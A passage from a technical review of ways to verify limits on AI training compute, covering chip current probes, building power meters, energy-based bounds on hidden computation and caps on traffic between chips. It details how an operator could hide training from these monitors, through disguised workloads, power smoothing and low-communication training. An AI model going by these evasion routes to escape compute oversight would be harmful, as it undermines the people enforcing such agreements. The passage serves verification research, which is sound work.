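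Neither failure causes an alarm, since the declared work still scores as normal. A verifier could test the monitor by running known training on the chip, but this can give false reassurance, because the monitor still flagged more than 99% of undisguised training with the 18 windows in place. A useful test run has to resemble the declared work as closely as a hidden run would.

Honest omissions are usually easier to notice. When both batches lacked recordings of an idle chip, the monitor was in alarm for 99.97% of the time the chip was idle. But when only the first batch lacked them, the idle recordings in the second batch raised the cut-off for an alarm. The monitor then missed all 188 hidden training episodes and gave no false alarms.

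The verifier therefore has to make sure that no training happens during the recording, even though it needs the monitor to detect training. Kimpson compares this to inspecting nuclear warheads against a reference warhead, where the hard part is showing that the reference is genuine. The recordings also go out of date. With a reference from a single session, the monitor flagged 29% of the same declared work on other days, so the verifier has to record over several sessions. If a data centre serves many models, the verifier would have to do this for every kind of work the centre declares. The method looks better suited to chips with a narrow, stable task, or chips that are supposed to be on but idle, than to those of a busy cloud provider.

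### A slow meter on the whole building

Kimpson and colleagues tried to detect training from the power draw of an entire data centre, using a meter that takes 20 readings a second. All of their facility traces are simulated, because operators do not share measurements on that scale. The training part of the simulation comes from *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads* (Ko and Zhu, 2025), a study of grid stability based on published measurements. The simulated training cycle lasts about a second, and power falls by roughly 30% while the chips communicate. Kimpson and colleagues wrote the inference part themselves and have not checked it against real traces.

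In the simulated data centre, one job takes 90% of the AI computing power, and eight small training and fine-tuning jobs share the rest. The detector has to determine whether the main job is training or inference.

Training is harder to detect from its rhythm when steps vary in length. Steps of equal length produce a sharp peak at one frequency, but overheating or a congested network can slow a run by tens of percent, for anything from tens of seconds to hours, which moves the peak. A standard test for a fixed frequency detected 98% of simulated runs with no such drift, but only 23% when the frequency wandered by 0.4 Hz.

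Kimpson and colleagues' detector follows the frequency as it drifts, using a method from sonar and from searches for gravitational waves. It cuts five minutes of readings into 36 overlapping frames of 16 seconds. In each frame, it measures how strongly the power oscillates at 23 frequencies between 0.3 and 1.7 Hz. It then picks one frequency per frame so as to get the highest possible score:

V = (1/36) × max [ Σ L(kⱼ, j) − Σ |kⱼ − kⱼ₋₁| ].

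Here kⱼ is the position, from 1 to 23, of the frequency picked in frame j. L is the logarithm of the oscillation's strength at that frequency, relative to the median for the frame. The second sum subtracts one point for every position that the path moves between neighbouring frames. A training run has a strong oscillation that moves gradually, so a path can follow it with little penalty. Inference also produces strong oscillations, but they jump between frequencies from frame to frame, and the penalty for following them cancels most of the gain. The Viterbi algorithm, which gives the tracker its name, finds the best path without trying every one.

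At a false-alarm rate of 1%, the tracker caught every unconcealed run when the drift was 0.4 Hz or less. Detection fell to 96% at 1.5 Hz, the largest drift tested. A modest meter is enough if it takes at least two readings a second and averages each over no more than half a second. At one reading a second, detection fell to 33%.

Real clusters may have a slower rhythm than the simulated one. Choukse and colleagues report that power can drop from more than once a second to once every tens of seconds, depending on the size of the job. A step longer than about 3.3 seconds puts the main rhythm below 0.3 Hz, outside the range the tracker searches. A verifier could search lower frequencies by using longer frames, but the published detection rates do not cover such runs, which may include some of the largest. The simulation is probably cautious about the depth of the drops, since its power falls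 by only 30%, compared with 80–95% in *EasyRider*.

The tracker also reacts to any regular rhythm, whatever causes it. Kimpson and colleagues simulated five loads that were not training but had a similar cycle, including inference requests arriving in regular bursts. Even classifiers that used seven features besides the tracker's score labelled at least 97% of these traces as training. A company that processes documents in large batches overnight might therefore set off the detector. Baker and colleagues class this kind of test as supplementary, because telling training from inference is too coarse to fully verify any part of an agreement. The rhythm also doesn't show how much computation a hidden run used. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* tries to bound that amount by other means.

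### What it costs to hide from the meter

Kimpson and colleagues tested eight kinds of concealment at 46 settings, assuming an operator who knows exactly how the detector works. At 43 of the settings, the detector caught at least 95% of five-minute windows. Two of the other three hid no more than 24% of windows and made training take at least 2.6 times as long.

The remaining setting hid 55% of windows. A later variant, the strongest concealment found, hid the 73% mentioned earlier. Neither slowed the chips, but both made the model learn less from the same amount of computation. In trials with a 30-million-parameter model, the setting that hid 55% needed 267% more computation to reach the same result, and the later variant needed 93% more.

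The whole-run test described earlier detected every run of the more computation-heavy kind within six hours, and 87% of runs of the less computation-heavy kind within a simulated day. With 93% more computation, the run of 10^26 operations on 32,000 chips would take 174 days instead of 90, or would need about 62,000 chips to finish in 90.

The 87% may be too high, because it is an average over runs whose rhythms the simulation drew at random. An operator who knows which rhythms are hard to detect would choose those.

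The amount of extra computation at frontier scale is also uncertain, though it seems safer to conclude that there would be some. Careful tuning brought the 93% down to 81%. For the version that needs more computation, a standard formula predicts between 53% and 184%, depending on how noisy the gradients are, but the trial gave 267%. A formula that is this far off for a small model is a poor guide to a model thousands of times larger.

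### Equipment that flattens the signal

Grid companies have their own reasons to want the rhythmic power swings from training removed. Large swings at certain frequencies can damage turbines, and Choukse and colleagues describe limits that utilities may set on oscillations between about 0.1 and 20 Hz. This range includes every frequency the tracker looks for, so data centres may remove the verifier's signal just by complying with the limits.

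Some of the equipment is already on sale. NVIDIA's *How New GB300 NVL72 Features Provide Steady Power for AI* describes racks with capacitors in their power supplies, which charge when the chips draw little power and discharge when the chips draw a lot. In a test during language model training, the capacitors removed most of the variation in power drawn from the grid and cut peak demand by 30%.

Whether this defeats the tracker depends on how much of the swing is left. In simulations by Kimpson and colleagues, removing half of the swing had almost no effect on detection, but removing 90% or more near the middle of the frequency range cut detection to 45–63%. The capacitors hold 65 joules per chip, enough to level a swing of about 310 watts if the chip spends 70% of a one-second cycle computing. Larger swings or slower cycles would leave part of the rhythm visible, unless other smoothing features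 removed it.

The verifier can respond by measuring on the chips' side of the storage, where the load is still uneven. It could also meter the storage itself, which charges and discharges in the same rhythm as the load. But in the new NVIDIA racks the storage sits inside the rack, so a single meter at the building's power input would no longer be enough. At 72 chips to a rack, the 32,000 chips in the example fill about 440 racks, and each would need its own meter.

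### Chip, rack or building

| | Current probe on one chip | Power meter on a building |
|---|---|---|
| Main sign of training | The optimiser update | The pause while all chips exchange gradients |
| Readings per second | 200,000 to 10 million in the two studies | At least 2 |
| Evidence so far | Real recordings from single chips | Simulation |
| Installation | Inside the servers, up to one device per chip | At the site's power input |
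| What it might reveal | The kind of work on each chip, and possibly details of the model | How busy the site is, when large runs start and stop, and how long a training step takes |

The probe has better evidence behind it but is much harder to use on a large scale. If a verifier fitted probes to only a few chips, the operator would see them and run forbidden work on other chips. Baker and colleagues think that accurate checks may need a sensor for every chip, which would mean making and installing millions of devices. They would accept one sensor per rack where a larger margin of error is tolerable.

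Probes are also a greater threat to confidentiality. Gargiulo and Kulp cite earlier attacks in which researchers recovered the design and weights of neural networks from physical traces. Slower sampling would probably reduce this risk without making detection much less accurate, since their classifier was still right 95% of the time with 38,000 readings a second. Two readings a second from a whole building reveal far less, although a military operator may not want to disclose even the timing of its large runs.

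The building meter is easier to install, and Scher and Thiergart suggest also using it to check for undeclared chips by comparing a site's actual power draw with the draw expected from its declared chips. A meter on each rack might be the best compromise. It could sit on the chips' side of any energy storage, and 72 chips working together should give a clearer rhythm than one. None of the three studies tested sensors at the rack level, so the case for them is inferred from the other two levels.

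For a run spread over several sites, a verifier might not need to enter any of them. Chaudhary, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *Detection of Synchronized AI Data Center Load Episodes Using SCADA Telemetry*, use the readings that grid operators already take at substations once a second. They calculate how much of the total variation belongs to a single pattern shared by all the substations. If N substations vary equally and each pair has a correlation of ρ, that share is

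(1 + (N − 1)ρ)/N.

The index measures how closely readings from different substations move together. With three substations, it ranges from one third, when the readings vary independently, to one, when they move exactly together. Chaudhary and colleagues tested it on a simulated grid with three AI data centres, as a tool for keeping the grid stable. It relies on shared surges of 10 to 30 seconds, because one reading a second is too infrequent to capture the ordinary training rhythm. It would also miss any training run that fits into a single site.

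## How much hidden computation a power reading cannot rule out

Recognising training cannot by itself show whether an operator has kept to a cap on computation. A site that openly runs a permitted training job shows the training rhythm all day, whether or not its chips do more work than the operator declared. Kimpson's check on supply current flags work that looks unlike the declaration, but it does not measure how much of that work there was. A power meter could in principle measure the amount, because every operation uses energy.

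*Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, October 2026) calculates how many hidden operations could fit within a power reading if the operator arranges the work to make the reading misleading. It uses only the total energy consumed over a period. The ups and downs of the power trace don't help count operations if the operator can vary the energy used per operation from moment to moment. Real chips have limits on how fast their power can change, so a more detailed analysis could probably set a somewhat lower limit on hidden operations.

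### Why one reading fits many workloads

The calculation starts from a simple model of a chip's power draw:

P = eR + P₀.

P is the power in watts, R is the number of operations per second, and e is the energy each operation uses. P₀ is the overhead, the power the chip draws whether or not it is computing. If e and P₀ were fixed, a verifier could subtract P₀ from P and divide by e to get R.

But the operator can change e, which depends on four things. The first is the number format, since operations on shorter numbers use less circuitry. Switching between 32-bit and 8-bit numbers changed the energy per operation 13.5-fold on an NVIDIA A100. The second is the data being processed, since a circuit uses energy when its bits flip. Varying the data changed the energy 1.88-fold. The third is how far away the data is stored. Fetching it from more distant memory added only 4% in these tests, though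 it would matter more for work that moves a lot of data. The fourth is the supply voltage, which Kimpson, Baker and Graham could not vary. They estimate from the physics of chips that it changes the energy about 1.5-fold. Across the first three factors, they measured values of e from 0.786 to 19.5 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) per operation.

Other measurements also show that the data being processed affects power draw. In *Understanding the Impact of Input Entropy on FPU, CPU, and GPU Power*, Bhalachandra, Austin and colleagues (2022) ran the same matrix multiplication on an A100 with identical entries and with random ones. The random version drew 398 watts instead of 239 and ran about 4% slower. Gregersen, Patel and Choukse also changed the data while keeping the matrices the same size, in *Input-Dependent Power Usage in GPUs*. According to *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and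 Scalable MoE Training* (2026), the largest change they found was nearly 40%, and they repeated some of the tests on other chips, including the H100.

A chip needs more voltage to run at a high clock speed, and the energy per operation rises with the square of the voltage. Afzal, Li and Panzlaff (2026), in *Modeling and Chasing the Energy-Efficiency Sweet Spots in Modern GPUs*, varied the clock speed of four NVIDIA chip models, including the A100 and H100. Above a certain speed, which depended on the chip and the workload, power grew faster than performance. An operator running a chip above that speed can do the same work with less energy by slowing the chip down.

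The same power reading can accompany different amounts of computation, and this is especially clear when a chip is at its power limit. Large matrix multiplications can push a chip to that limit, and it then lowers its clock speed to stay there. In *Joule is FLOP*, Liu, Mo and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of multiplication on a B200 limited to 1,000 watts. Their program finished about 5% faster than NVIDIA's best program for the same multiplication because it used less energy moving data. A meter would have shown about 1,000 watts for both.

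### The formula for the largest hidden share

Kimpson, Baker and Graham find the largest amount of work an operator could hide by comparing the most energy an honest operator might use with the least a cheating operator might use. They assume the verifier knows how many operations the operator declared and can confirm their number format. In their main example, the declared work uses 16-bit floating-point numbers (fp16) and the hidden work uses 8-bit integers (int8), the lowest-energy arithmetic an A100 offers.

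| Symbol | Meaning | A100 value |
|---|---|---|
| M | Most operations per second the chip can do in the declared format | 312 trillion |
| h | Share of M that the declared work uses | Chosen by the operator |
| e₁, e₂ | Lowest and highest energy per declared operation | 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules |
| c | Lowest energy that one hidden operation adds | 0.51 picojoules |
| D | Difference between the highest and lowest possible overhead | 41.2 watts |
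| γ | Peak speed in the hidden format divided by M | 2 |

The declared work runs at hM operations per second. An honest operator draws at most e₂hM watts for it, plus the highest overhead. A cheating operator may need only e₁hM watts for the same work, plus the lowest overhead. The cheating operator can use the difference, (e₂ − e₁)hM + D, for hidden work without drawing more power than an honest one might. Dividing the difference by c gives the hidden operations per second, and dividing again by M gives their share of the chip's declared capacity.

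Hidden work also needs free time on the chip. The declared work takes up at least a share h of the time, so at most 1 − h is left. In that time, the chip can do at most (1 − h)γ times its declared capacity. The largest hidden share, β, is the smaller of the two limits:

β(h) = min { [(e₂ − e₁)h + D/M] / c , (1 − h)γ }.

More declared work gives more cover but leaves less free time. The first limit therefore rises with h while the second falls, and the worst case is where they meet. With s = (e₂ − e₁)/c and b = D/(cM), the share at that point is

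β* = γ(s + b)/(s + γ).

On the A100, s is 2.14 and b is 0.26, which gives β* = 1.16. The limits meet when the declared work uses 42% of capacity. In that case, the same average reading of 388 watts has two explanations:

| | Honest operator | Cheating operator |
|---|---|---|
| Declared work, 131 trillion operations per second | 287 watts | 144 watts |
| Overhead | 101 watts | 60 watts |
| Hidden work, 361 trillion operations per second | None | 184 watts |
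| Total | 388 watts | 388 watts |

The hidden share can exceed 1 because the chip does 8-bit operations twice as fast as 16-bit ones. An A100 doing only hidden 8-bit work would reach a share of 2, so the meter rules out less than half of the physically possible range.

The energy values come from three experiments. The first measured matrix multiplications in 60 combinations of number format, memory use and data. The second recorded the power of an idle chip, which ranged from 62.9 to 96.2 watts depending on what the chip had done before. Kimpson, Baker and Graham widened that range by 5% at each end to allow for meter error. In the third, they added increasing amounts of work to a fixed ten-second period and measured how much the total energy rose. This increase is the right measure of the energy hidden work uses, because the chip's overhead is present with or without the hidden operations.

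### A test with matched energy

The 1.16 figure is an upper limit that assumes the declared work, the overhead and the hidden work can all use as little energy as possible at the same time. To see how much an operator could hide in practice, Kimpson, Baker and Graham compared pairs of ten-second runs on another A100. Both runs in a pair did the same amount of declared work, but one also did hidden work while using about the same total energy. They counted the hidden work as undetected if that run's energy stayed within three standard deviations of the average for runs without hidden work.

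When the declared work used 10% of capacity, the hidden work reached 0.19 times the chip's declared capacity. It reached 0.29 at 15% and 0.41 at 21.6%. The formula allows 0.72 at that last level, but no single run reached all the extremes together. The actual worst case for this set-up therefore lies between 0.41 and 1.16. Using the speeds the test programs achieved, instead of the chip's published peaks, lowers the upper figure to 0.91.

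The test is convincing evidence that a large number of operations can go undetected by a power meter, but weaker evidence that as much useful training could. The hidden operations used about 0.54 picojoules each, while in a further experiment, part of a real language model processing real text used at least 2.53 picojoules per operation. The same spare energy would have powered only about a fifth as many of those operations.

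The upper figure could also be too low. Kimpson, Baker and Graham could not set the clock speed on the computing service they used, and it stayed between 1,335 and 1,410 megahertz while they measured the range of energy used per operation. The A100's maximum is 1,410 megahertz, so an operator could run the chip much more slowly. Both declared and hidden operations might then use less energy than any they measured, which they acknowledge could raise the bound.

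### What more access and stronger assumptions add

Kimpson, Baker and Graham then calculate how far the bound falls as the verifier learns or assumes more. Each row below keeps the conditions of the rows above it. The last column scales the single-chip result up to the number of A100s that could hide 10^25 operations, the European threshold, in 90 days. That number is only a rough guide, because there is no bound yet for a whole facility, where the operator can also choose how to spread the work across chips.

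| What the verifier has | Type of gain | Largest hidden share | A100s needed to hide 10^25 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the number of chips and their peak speed | Starting point | 2 | 2,100 |
| Power readings and a confirmed number format | Access | 1.16 | 3,600 |
| Clock speed and memory use | Access | Not calculated | Not calculated |
| The ability to re-run the declared work | Access | 0.34 | 12,000 |
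| A higher minimum cost for hidden work | Assumption | 0.071 | 58,000 |
| A narrower range for the overhead | Assumption | 0.059 | 70,000 |

Re-execution lets the verifier measure how much energy the declared work uses when run on the same data the operator used. The range of 1.10 to 2.19 picojoules per operation then shrinks to the difference between the verifier's chips and the operator's. Measurements on three more A100s were within 2–3% of those on the first. Kimpson, Baker and Graham assume a difference of 0.05 picojoules per operation, which gives a bound of 0.34. For chips from different makers, they suggest the difference might be 0.2 picojoules, which would raise the bound to 0.54.

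Liu and colleagues' results suggest that predicting a chip's energy use closely is achievable but takes work. Their model predicted a B200's energy use with an average error of 0.69%, based on detailed counts of what the chip did. Assuming a fixed energy per operation gave an average error of 5.9% and a worst error of 25%. They had to refit the model to each card, even when two cards were the same type, and the model also had to suit the kind of data being processed.

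Re-execution helps little if the verifier does not know the clock speed the operator used. The operator could have run the declared work at a different voltage, so the verifier's measurement might be wrong by a factor of about 1.5. The bound then stays at about 1, hardly better than with the meter alone. Kimpson, Baker and Graham mention three possible solutions: the chip could report its clock speed in a form the verifier can trust, the facility could lock the speed, or an antenna beside the rack could pick it up. They consider none of these deployable today, so a verifier would need future equipment to achieve the 0.34.

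The remaining steps involve no new measurement of the operator's chips. The bound falls from 0.34 to 0.071 because each hidden operation is assumed to use at least 2.53 picojoules, the figure from the experiment with part of a real language model. The earlier figure of 0.51 picojoules came from multiplying zeros, which is useless for training a model. Excluding such work is reasonable, but 2.53 picojoules may be too high a minimum. In the first experiment, large fp16 multiplications on varied data used at most 2.19 picojoules per operation, or about 1.8 after subtracting their share of the overhead. Using 1.8 in the formula gives a bound of about 0.10. Kimpson, Baker and Graham present their figure as a case study and do not claim that all useful computation uses that much energy.

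The last step assumes the overhead of a chip already in use, rather than one just switched on. This is a safer assumption, because in the worst case the chip is busy throughout. It lowers the bound only slightly, to 0.059. About 70% of the remaining bound comes from uncertainty about the overhead, so a trusted on-site measurement of it would lower the bound more, to 0.030.

A milder assumption is that hidden work has to use 16-bit numbers, as Kimpson, Baker and Graham expect of frontier training. Under this assumption, the bound is 0.66 with the meter alone and 0.23 with re-execution. The assumption may hold for the A100, but newer chips also support 8-bit floating-point numbers, which Liu and colleagues used in many of their tests. If developers can train large models mostly in such formats, a verifier of newer chips could not rely on it.

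All these figures come from one chip model and readings of its own energy counter. A real verifier would use an external meter, which also measures cooling and power supply losses. That would make the overhead less certain and the bound weaker.

### What the added access discloses

A power meter alone reveals little about a model, but it also rules out little hidden computation. Confirming the number format would disclose only a minor technical detail, if the verifier can do it without seeing the rest of the work. Reading the clock speed discloses little more, although an antenna close enough to pick it up might also pick up signals that reveal something about the model.

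Re-execution is far more intrusive. The energy a computation uses depends on its data, so whoever re-runs it needs the operator's code, model weights and inputs, which for inference include users' prompts. This sacrifices privacy, the main advantage of a power meter, unless the work can be re-run on computers that hide its contents from the verifier.

Assumptions don't require the operator to disclose anything, but they can be wrong, and an operator who knows them can look for computations that violate them. They also account for much of the improvement in the bound. Re-execution lowers it by a factor of 3.4, and the two assumptions that follow lower it by a further factor of 5.8. Without re-execution, the formula gives a bound of about 0.4 if each hidden operation uses at least 2.53 picojoules, nearly as low as the 0.34 from re-execution alone.

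The access a verifier should ask for depends on the size of the site. By the rough scaling above, a site with 2,000 A100s could not reach 10^25 operations in 90 days even if it did nothing else, so the verifier needs only a reliable count of its chips. At 10,000 chips, a verifier with only a power meter could miss a run of that size, but re-execution with a known clock speed would probably rule it out. At 100,000 chips, even the lowest bound of 0.059 would not rule out such a run, and the verifier would need evidence other than power readings.

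## The case for measuring and limiting traffic volume

Traffic between chips provides evidence that does not depend on power readings. Supporters of measuring it argue that large-scale training needs so much more traffic than inference that a verifier can tell them apart by volume, without reading the data. They also want to cap the volume. If groups of chips can exchange only as much data as serving users requires, a large training run becomes too slow to be worth attempting.

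### Why copies of a model communicate in training

Copies of a model in training have to average their gradients after every step. Copies that serve users can work separately, so they only need to receive prompts and send answers.

Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026), in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, estimate the difference for DeepSeek-R1, a model with 671 billion parameters. At two bytes each, its gradients come to 1.34 terabytes. If a training step takes 10 seconds, each copy has to send about 134 gigabytes a second and receive as much. For inference, they assume a rack of 72 chips that each process 10,000 tokens a second. (Tokens are the words and word fragments that a language model reads and writes.) At two bytes per token, the rack's traffic is

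72 × 10,000 × 2 = 1.44 million bytes per second,

or about 1.4 megabytes. Training needs almost 100,000 times as much. Both figures are rough, but they would have to be wrong by several powers of ten to close the gap.

Scher and Thiergart worked out the theory in 2024, drawing on an earlier proposal to manufacture chips in fixed sets, with fast links inside each set and very slow links to anything outside it. Their version uses network equipment instead of new chips, so operators could add it to existing data centres. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes the fixed-set design and a looser option, an adjustable cap on how many chips can connect.

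Scher and Thiergart give the example of Llama 3.1, a model with 405 billion parameters, running on pods of 128 H100 chips with fast links to one another. Training requires 131 gigabytes a second of traffic in each direction per pod, while serving users requires at most 85 kilobytes a second, about 1.5 million times less. They suggest a physical switch with two settings, normal speed and 1 megabit (125 kilobytes) a second. Cameras and occasional inspections would show which setting a pod was using, so the verifier would not need to see code, weights or data.

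### A test on four chips

Sarbakysh and Moskvin tested the idea on two servers with two A100 chips each, joined by a 100-gigabit link. A monitoring program counted the bytes that passed between the servers. They trained a Llama model with 8 billion parameters and a smaller Mixtral model. They ran inference with a Llama model with 70 billion parameters, an image generator and a video generator.

| Workload | Traffic between the two servers |
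|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 1–3 gigabytes a second |
| Low-communication training | Mostly none, with bursts of 150–200 megabytes a second |
| Image generation | Up to about 700 kilobytes a second |
| Text inference | About 10 kilobytes a second |

Video generation used less of the link than image generation, because each clip takes so long to compute. Once the models had loaded, all the inference workloads stayed below 1 megabyte a second, which Sarbakysh and Moskvin chose as their limit. Their monitor raises an alert if traffic stays above that limit or if more than 2 gigabytes pass in an hour.

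Images come close to this limit even though the test server received only one request every two seconds. A rack of 72 chips could produce many more images than that, so a single limit would not suit every operator. Sarbakysh and Moskvin expect the two sides to negotiate a higher limit where an operator can show that its inference needs one, but a higher limit also leaves more room for training. Scher and Thiergart suggest restricting many pods to text and overseeing the rest more closely.

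Loading a model at a practical speed also breaks the limit. At 1 megabyte a second, the 1.34 terabytes of weights in the DeepSeek example would take more than 15 days to reach a pod. At Scher and Thiergart's lower cap, loading Llama 3.1 would take about 75 days. They propose allowing full-speed transfers occasionally, perhaps once every 48 hours. Sarbakysh and Moskvin point out that loading only moves data inwards, whereas training needs traffic both ways, so the exception could apply only to incoming data. They also suggest sending the weights through a server that the verifier trusts, which would check that the model is permitted. That would be safer for the verifier, but the operator would have to trust the server with its weights.

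The test setup was very different from a real data centre. It used four chips, and the links inside each server were about 20 times slower than those in a typical production cluster. The monitor was ordinary software on the operator's own machines, and Sarbakysh and Moskvin acknowledge that a developer could easily make it report false figures. They mention a prototype developed around the same time by the firm Amodo, which limits bandwidth with separate network processors and is closer to what a treaty would need.

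Real inference may also communicate more than the test suggests. *Benchmarking Methodology for AI Inference Serving Network Fabrics* (Calabria, Pignataro and colleagues, 2026) describes systems that spread inference over hundreds or thousands of chips, with some chips processing prompts and others generating answers. An earlier version of the draft, *AI Inference Fabric Benchmarking* (IETF, 2026), calls inference a dominant user of network capacity in data centres. In the text test, one server held the whole model, so none of the traffic between chips crossed the measured link. The large gap between training and inference traffic should persist in a real cluster only if each pod is big enough to hold a complete serving system.

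### Training that communicates less

The main threat to a cap is training that needs less traffic. In the best-known method, DiLoCo (short for distributed low-communication training), each group of chips holds a full copy of the model and trains it alone for many steps. The groups then share how far their weights have moved, average these changes and continue from the result. They can also compress the changes before sending them. The bandwidth each group needs is

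B = G/(cHt),

where G is the size of a full set of gradients, c is the compression factor, H is the number of steps between exchanges, and t is the length of a step. If B is higher than the cap, the run slows down by roughly B divided by the cap.

When Sarbakysh and Moskvin's two servers exchanged changes only once every 500 steps, total traffic fell about a hundredfold, from over 10 terabytes to about 100 gigabytes. The monitor still detected the run because each exchange produced a burst far above 1 megabyte a second.

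This shows that the alert worked, but not that the cap would have stopped the run. Sarbakysh and Moskvin report no training run with the limit in force. They conclude that a hard limit of 1 megabyte a second would stop training from finishing in a reasonable time, which is clearly right for ordinary training. But the low-communication run could have sent its 100 gigabytes at that speed in about 28 hours. The ordinary run probably took about an hour and a half, judging by its traffic, so the cap would have slowed the low-communication run perhaps twentyfold, or less with compression.

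Compression can reduce the traffic much further. In *Covenant-72B*, Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) trained a 72-billion-parameter model over ordinary internet connections. Each participant had at least eight B200 chips, and every 30 steps they exchanged model changes that had been compressed more than 146-fold. The finished model scored slightly higher than Meta's Llama 2 70B on a broad test of knowledge and slightly lower on several tests of common sense, although Meta had trained its model on nearly twice as much text. The earlier experiments that Seferis and Fist relied on had reached only a billion parameters.

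Scher and Thiergart allowed for such progress when they set their cap, assuming that less frequent exchange and compression would each cut the required bandwidth by a factor of 100. Together, these savings would lower the bandwidth needed to train Llama 3.1 from 131 gigabytes a second to 13.1 megabytes a second. Their cap of 125 kilobytes a second would still slow such a run about a hundredfold. Under the same assumptions, Sarbakysh and Moskvin's looser cap would slow training of the 671-billion-parameter model by a factor of only 13, or about 3 if exchanges happen every 500 steps.

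These slowdowns assume that the two savings multiply and that the model learns as much as before, which nobody has shown at this scale. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* uses a simulator that allows for some loss of learning, and its results are more favourable to a cap. It models a run of 10^25 operations spread over sites that each have at most the computing power of 16 H100s. With 100-megabit connections, the hardware costs $31 million, about three times as much as a single cluster. With 10-megabit connections, slightly faster than Sarbakysh and Moskvin's cap, it costs $2.8 billion, roughly 270 times as much as a single cluster. But the simulator extrapolates from experiments with at most 16 billion parameters and 16 copies of the model.

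A penalty between 3 and 270 is too uncertain to base an agreement on. Only trials that run models much larger than 8 billion parameters under a cap would narrow the range.

The penalty is also likely to shrink, because developers have commercial reasons to reduce communication. Google's *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) aims to stop single chip failures from holding up a whole run. In a simulation of 2.4 million chips, a single tightly connected group spent 40% of its time on useful work, compared with 86% for 16 loosely connected groups. If such methods become normal, an operator would no longer need special expertise to train with little traffic.

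The verifier could respond by lowering the cap, but not below what inference needs. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* uses Google's published token counts to estimate that each rack receives about 20 kilobytes of input a second on average, and suggests a limit of 100 kilobytes a second. This is a tenth of Sarbakysh and Moskvin's limit and close to Scher and Thiergart's.

Even so, according to the post, communication limits alone probably would not slow training much, especially reinforcement learning, which is largely inference. It suggests adding regular memory wipes. At 100 kilobytes a second, even a small model of 3 gigabytes takes about eight hours to load, so a wipe every few minutes would erase it before it finished loading. Approved models would reload through a separate fast channel. Proving that a wipe was thorough would be difficult, because more than 99.99%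 of a rack's memory would have to be erased.

### Pods too small to train in

Low-communication training needs a full copy of the model in each group of chips. *Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification*, an August 2026 design brief from the verification technology company Lucid Computing, proposes limiting the size of pods so that they can't hold a full copy of the largest models.

In the proposal's main example, each pod is a rack of 72 NVIDIA GB200 chips with 13.5 terabytes of fast memory. That is enough to serve a model with 6 trillion parameters, Lucid's estimate for the largest current models. The proposal is meant to prevent a run that would train a model ten times that size. Even at 8 bytes per parameter, half the conventional figure of roughly 16 that Lucid gives, one copy of that model would fill 480 terabytes and need 36 racks, or 16 if the operator also used the host processors'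 slower memory.

The operator would then have to split every copy across many pods, with each pod handling some of the model's layers. For every token, the pods would pass each other intermediate results in both the forward and backward pass. These results are far larger than the tokens. Scher and Thiergart calculated that their cap would let through only about 12.5 tokens a second this way, compared with 2.6 million in Meta's training of Llama 3.1.

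Lucid's cap is much looser, at 1 gigabit (125 megabytes) a second per pod, averaged over a minute. This is at least twice what the company expects from the busiest legitimate mix of text and images. To make up for the looser cap, a router assigns every incoming request to a random pod out of at least 100, and pods cannot contact each other directly. A pod with an intermediate result therefore cannot choose to send it to the pod that holds the next layers. Lucid estimates the resulting slowdown as at least

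τ × 2(S − 1) × b / (fβ).

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in Lucid's low estimate |
|---|---|---|
| τ | Tokens per second that one pod could train on without restrictions | 12,000 |
| S | Pods needed to hold one copy of the model | 16 |
| b | Bytes per token in each transfer between pods, after fourfold compression | About 8,200 |
| f | Share of pods that can use a given transfer | 1/16 |
| β | Cap on each pod's incoming traffic | 125 million bytes per second |

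At full training speed, each pod would have to receive about 3 gigabytes of useful data a second. Only one transfer in 16 reaches a pod that can use it, so the total rises to about 47 gigabytes a second, roughly 370 times the cap. Lucid rounds this down to a factor of 350 and considers 1,000 to 10,000 more likely. In its example, a training run of 10^27 operations that would normally take 440 racks about three months would take 10,000 racks around four years under the restrictions.

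These are a company's estimates for its own design, which nobody has yet built or attacked. Anthropic's Claude, a language model, produced the appendix that contains the calculation. The arithmetic is easy to check, but the result depends on whether the appendix covers the best way to train under these restrictions. According to the appendix, the penalty could be only 140 if two unproven techniques work. Its survey of existing methods was already out of date, since it lists the largest public low-communication run as about 10 billion parameters, five months after the larger Covenant-72B run. That error does not change the estimate of 350, because each participant in those runs holds a full copy of the model.

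The random router accounts for a factor of 16 in the low estimate. If the operator could decide which pods each router serves, the penalty might fall to about 25, so Lucid proposes that an auditor assign pods at random and reshuffle them regularly. The router also makes the penalty grow with model size. *Unextractable Protocol Models* (2026) notes that splitting a model across machines takes less communication, relative to computation, as models get larger. But in Lucid's design, a larger model needs more pods per copy and a smaller share of pods can use each transfer, which together more than cancel that saving.

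For smaller models, the protection weakens quickly. With the other assumptions unchanged, the formula gives a penalty of about 75 for a model twice the size of today's largest. A model that fits in one pod's memory during training does not have to be split at all, and Lucid says its estimate does not cover such models. At the conventional 16 bytes per parameter, Llama 3.1 takes up about 6.5 terabytes, less than half of a rack's 13.5 terabytes. Its training used about 3.8 × 10^25 operations, nearly four times the European threshold. With Scher and Thiergart's assumed savings, each pod would need 13.1 megabytes a second, about a tenth of Lucid's cap. Random routing would not help much, because every pod could use the same averaged changes.

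| | Scher and Thiergart | Sarbakysh and Moskvin | Lucid Computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cap | 0.125 megabytes a second | 1 megabyte a second | 125 megabytes a second |
| Applies to | A pod of 128 chips | A server; two chips in the test | A rack of 72 chips |
| Model used for the estimate or test | 405 billion parameters | 8 billion parameters | 60 trillion parameters |
| Slowdown of low-communication training | About 100 | Not measured | At least 350 |
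| Evidence | Calculation | Alerts tested on four chips | Calculation |

The figure of 350 therefore does not make Lucid's design the strictest of the three. The design supports a ban on models much larger than today's, but capping runs at 10^25 or 10^26 operations would need limits closer to Scher and Thiergart's.

### What operators would have to change

Measuring and limiting traffic volume appeals to operators because nobody reads their data. All traffic can stay encrypted, and the verifier doesn't need the model's weights or users' prompts, unlike with network taps that record content. Traffic timing can still reveal something about a model and its users, but much less than the data itself would.

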